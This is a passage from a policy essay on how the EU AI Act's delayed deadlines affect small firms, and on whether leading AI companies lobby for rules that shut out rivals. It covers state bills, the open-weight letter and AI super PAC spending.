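The omnibus gave countries another year, until 2 August 2027, to open a sandbox. A sandbox that opened on that date would give a maker of hiring tools four months before the duties start. The omnibus also lets the AI Office run an EU-level sandbox with priority for smaller companies. ACT's *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026) calls access to it "a promise, not yet a guarantee", because the entry requirements are still unclear.

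### Whether the delay helps newcomers

A company with 100 staff that would have spent €71,400 a year maintaining a quality system saves about €95,000 from a 16-month delay. After that, it pays the same €71,400 a year. ACT, a trade group for small app developers that has received much of its money from Apple, welcomed the extension of relief to small mid-caps but says that companies got too few templates and support tools.

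SMEunited, which represents small businesses across Europe, supported the delay because small firms need clear rules and suitable tools before they start to comply, according to EUbusiness' *SMEunited commends pragmatic approach in the Digital Package to ensure SME readiness* (2025). The delay meets that need only if the standards arrive in time. Companies need six to 12 months to apply a standard, so those selling hiring tools need the standards between December 2026 and June 2027. The European Economic and Social Committee's *Digital Omnibus* recommended tying the deadlines to the availability of standards and the capacity of assessment bodies, but the final dates are fixed. If the standards are late again, a large company can pay lawyers to interpret the Act without them, while a small one may have to guess or postpone its product.

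Companies that prepared early gained least. KI Bundesverband (2026), the German AI association, quotes a mid-sized industrial company that spent heavily on staff and consultants "without any of this generating real value for the product". The company would have had to spend some of that money eventually, but a competitor that waited kept it for longer.

The delay may also favor established products. Under Article 111, a system already on the market when the high-risk duties start is exempt unless its design changes significantly. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could avoid duties that apply to a rival launched in January 2028. This gives start-ups a reason to launch before the deadline, but later entrants would face established competitors with lower compliance costs. The advantage may not last long, since AI products change often. It also ends in August 2030 for systems meant for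 public authorities.

The relief has critics on both sides. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". DIGITALEUROPE wanted lawmakers to pass the delay quickly and then take time to fix overlapping requirements. In *Digital Omnibus*, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance supports simpler rules but argues that small firms also need public contracts and industrial policy, because Europe imports 80 percent of its digital services. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that digital-rights groups think the wider package already goes too far.

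Nobody can yet measure how many small firms use the simplified documents, because the duties they cover haven't taken effect. An earlier exemption is a reason to be cautious about how many will benefit. The GDPR excuses companies with fewer than 250 staff from keeping some records, but not if they handle personal data regularly, which most do.

### What customers can still demand

Smaller companies still have to meet their customers' requirements. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that supplies a component, tool or AI model for someone else's high-risk system must agree in writing on the information and technical access the customer needs. The article exempts free, open-source tools but has no exception for small suppliers, and the omnibus made breaches punishable by fines. A five-person company that sells speech recognition to a maker of medical devices would have to negotiate this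 agreement with the manufacturer's lawyers.

The same article helps start-ups when they are the customers. Start-ups building on another company's model have had trouble getting information about it, and the omnibus added AI models to the products whose suppliers must sign such an agreement. The article also requires the original maker of an AI system to hand over documents and explain known failures when another company turns that system into a high-risk one. But this duty does not apply if the maker has clearly said that customers may not use its system this way. A large developer could put that prohibition in its standard terms, and start-ups would then have to find another supplier or negotiate an exception.

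The simplified documentation form has a similar limit. Official assessment bodies must accept it, but a buyer such as a bank can still ask a start-up with 20 staff for the full version. Buyers are the people most likely to ask for the documents, because makers of most stand-alone systems, including hiring tools, assess their own products.

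## Whether the largest AI companies lobby for rules that shut out rivals

The start-up investors say incumbents seek costly rules to keep newcomers out. If they are right, the leading AI companies should ask for expensive requirements, resist exemptions for smaller rivals and spend money on politicians who favor regulation. The companies' public record since 2023 fits this prediction in a few places and contradicts it in more.

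### From licensing to the state laws

The best evidence that the largest AI companies lobby for rules that shut out rivals comes from May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a Senate committee. He proposed a federal agency that would license work on the most capable AI models and could revoke a company's license, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he asked for "licensing or registration", with internal and external testing before release. He also wrote that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before release and had let an outside group examine it. OpenAI was therefore asking the government to require much of what it already did, while a new competitor would have had to build those practices from scratch. However, the agency could also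 have denied OpenAI a license.

Microsoft also proposed licenses that month for the most capable models and for the data centers that run them, and it already operated such data centers. Google opposed a new AI agency and wanted existing regulators to oversee AI. OpenAI was also asking for lighter treatment in Europe. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, which Time published in June 2023, it argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself. In May 2025, Altman told the Senate that regulation should be sensible and "not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

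Companies have since taken sides on several specific rules.

| Rule | Backed or accepted it | Opposed it or wanted less |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Elon Musk, who ran xAI; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft; xAI for the safety chapter only | Meta |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic | OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz |
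| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | OpenAI and Anthropic, once the governor had negotiated a lighter version | Andreessen Horowitz |

California's SB 1047 is the hardest case to reconcile with the claim that the largest AI companies lobby for rules that shut out rivals. The bill would have imposed costly duties on developers of very expensive models and spared nearly every start-up, yet most of the companies it covered fought it. OpenAI wrote to the bill's author that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should handle the issue instead. Meta warned that it would discourage companies from releasing open models.

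Anthropic, the large developer most open to the bill, also used its influence to soften it. In July 2024 it offered to support the bill if legislators made changes, such as dropping a new state agency and limiting the penalties companies could face before any harm had occurred. Legislators adopted many of these changes. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it wasn't certain.

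OpenAI made a narrower request on SB 53, asking the governor to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU Code or had a testing agreement with the federal government. This would have saved OpenAI some duplicate paperwork without adding to anyone else's. In New York, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complained that an early version of the RAISE Act was too broad and could endanger smaller companies. A company trying to burden smaller rivals would be unlikely to make that complaint. The early version allowed fines of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations. The final law lowered those limits to $1 million and $3 million.

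### Sacks's accusation and Anthropic's reply

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser and a venture capitalist, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was replying to a post in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called AI a "real and mysterious creature" (Nextgov, 2025, *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

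Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He wrote that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption to protect start-ups. He also wrote that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

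The exemption is strong evidence against the simplest form of the accusation, because a company trying to keep out start-ups would oppose it. Anthropic was already far above the threshold. The argument about customers is weaker, because it applies to start-ups that build products on Claude but not to those that train competing models.

Anthropic's later proposals reach somewhat further. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. MiniMax and Z.ai would have been exempt based on their 2025 accounts. The framework could cover a well-funded newcomer with no revenue, which would face only the lighter duties under California's law. Paperwork would cost such a company a tiny share of its research budget, so any power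 to block its models would matter more.

The dispute resumed in August 2026. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* reports that Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors". Sacks predicted that models would wait in long queues for testing and approval. This objection is stronger than the one about paperwork, because a delay can hurt a company with no product on sale even if the test is free. Large companies are affected too. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

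### The open-weight letter

In July 2026, the strength of Moonshot's Kimi K3 led some US officials to consider restricting Chinese open-weight models, which gave closed developers a chance to get rid of cheap competition. On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies published a letter defending open weights. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the signers, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

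The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 signatories by August 3, including Amazon, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and SpaceX, which owns xAI. It asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and defends distillation as a common technique. Many signatories stood to gain from open models. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers. OpenAI and Google had less to gain because their best models are closed, so their signatures are evidence against the claim that the largest companies lobby for rules that shut out rivals. But signing required little of them, and both companies signed only after people had noticed their names were missing.

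Anthropic never signed, and Amodei replied in a post on its website that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals. He asked instead for tighter controls on chip exports, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

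Anthropic could still gain a lot from those policies. A crackdown on distillation would make it harder for rivals to catch up cheaply. A safety test with identical rules for everyone could also be much harder for open models to pass, because a closed developer can add monitoring and refusals, while anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. Removable safeguards also make a dangerous open model riskier, so there are both safety and commercial reasons to support the same rule, and we can infer little about Anthropic's motive from its support.

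### Preemption and election money

Large companies have pushed harder to stop state AI laws than to get them passed. In 2025, lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft urged the Senate to keep a ten-year ban on such laws in a budget bill, according to the Financial Times. Anthropic opposed the ban, and senators removed it by 99 votes to 1.

OpenAI now wants Congress to pass a federal law similar to the Illinois one and to override "state laws that seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks", as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. The Institute for Security and Technology objects in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that OpenAI's plan describes preemption far more fully than the thresholds, measurements and assessors it would depend on. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that Anthropic asked Congress in June 2026 not to block state rules without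 a "rigorous" federal law. Since the state frontier laws put their heavier duties only on large developers, overriding them would mainly save those developers money and would do little to raise their rivals' costs unless the federal law had lower thresholds.

Two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited money on elections, fought over AI regulation in 2026. Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, had raised over $100 million by June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who reportedly gave $25 million each (The Next Web, 2026). The nonprofit arm of the rival network, Public First, which wants tighter rules, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80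 million*, 2026). Anthropic has given that nonprofit $40 million on condition that none of it is used to influence elections, according to Anthropic (2026). Amodei gave $1 million of his own to the network.

Meta funds super PACs in Texas and California and backs another with Google, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

The start-up investors' own donations are hard to reconcile with their claim that the biggest AI companies want regulation to shut out start-ups. The investors and OpenAI's president fund the same super PAC, which aims to elect opponents of heavy regulation. Anthropic is the only large developer whose money clearly supports the other side.

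The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature and ran for Congress. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, $21.3 million of it for or against Bores. An early ad against him said that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" (WYSU, 2026). Bores lost, but the winner "told them both to get lost", according to the headline of Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026). After that, the networks put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races.

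Crypto and AI super PACs got little for their spending in November. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counts nine losses for them in the first 12 competitive races to be decided. Crypto groups spent about $170 million of the $250 million, so the total reflects their spending more than that of AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that in the general election AI super PACs lost their biggest bet and most of the Republicans they backed were defeated.

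### What research on influence has found

Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) asked 17 AI policy experts how companies try to shape American AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials consider, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control over the information officials receive. The experts worried mainly about weak or missing regulation, which suggests that they saw little danger of companies obtaining rules that were too strict.

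Interviews show what experts believe, so they can't measure how often companies succeed. Some of the channels would also be hard to detect in lobbying records. For example, if officials come to see safety as a matter for company testing, nobody needs to ask them to drop stricter rules. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge (2025) similarly argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies' safety tests and benchmarks can steer governments toward voluntary standards that the industry controls.

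*A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, compared almost 1,700 public comments on about 30 federal rules with the final texts. It found that agencies tended to move toward what businesses had asked for but not toward what other commenters wanted. Researchers could measure influence on AI laws the same way, by comparing each company's letters with successive drafts. The changes to SB 1047 made the bill less burdensome. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, notes that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors.

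### Three ways to read the record

Companies may support rules they already follow because those rules cost them little and bind rivals. OpenAI's acceptance of transparency rules after it fought SB 1047 is consistent with a company supporting rules that cost it little. It is harder to show that the rules burden rivals, because the state laws require little of small rivals and large ones can easily pay. If testing costs 0.07 percent of a project's budget, as The Future Society estimates, forcing Meta or xAI to do the same testing would give OpenAI almost no cost advantage. This explanation would be much stronger if a company that supported a duty started lobbying against exemptions, or asked for a standard that only its own methods could meet.

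Companies may also support rules because their leaders worry about the risks. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). A month after the Fable 5 order, which had cut Anthropic off from its own customers, the company still wanted governments to be able to block dangerous models. Neither fact proves that this concern is sincere, since a slowdown can preserve the leading company's advantage, and a company that has just faced a sudden order might prefer a predictable legal process. Sincere concern would be easier to believe if Anthropic kept asking for strict rules after falling behind, or supported a rule that clearly hurt it more than its competitors.

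Most of these companies appear mainly to oppose binding rules, or to accept mild ones to avoid something worse. This interpretation explains the fight over SB 1047, the campaign to override state laws and most of the election money. It fits Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz better than Anthropic, with OpenAI somewhere in between. The claim that they seek rules to shut out rivals would be much stronger if emails or meeting notes showed them privately asking officials to remove small-firm exemptions that they praised in public.

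A rule can also help incumbents that never wanted it. American technology companies lobbied hard against early drafts of the GDPR, but when the law took effect, websites dropped Google's smaller rivals. Similarly, Kahn says that large chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the rules may well be worth having.
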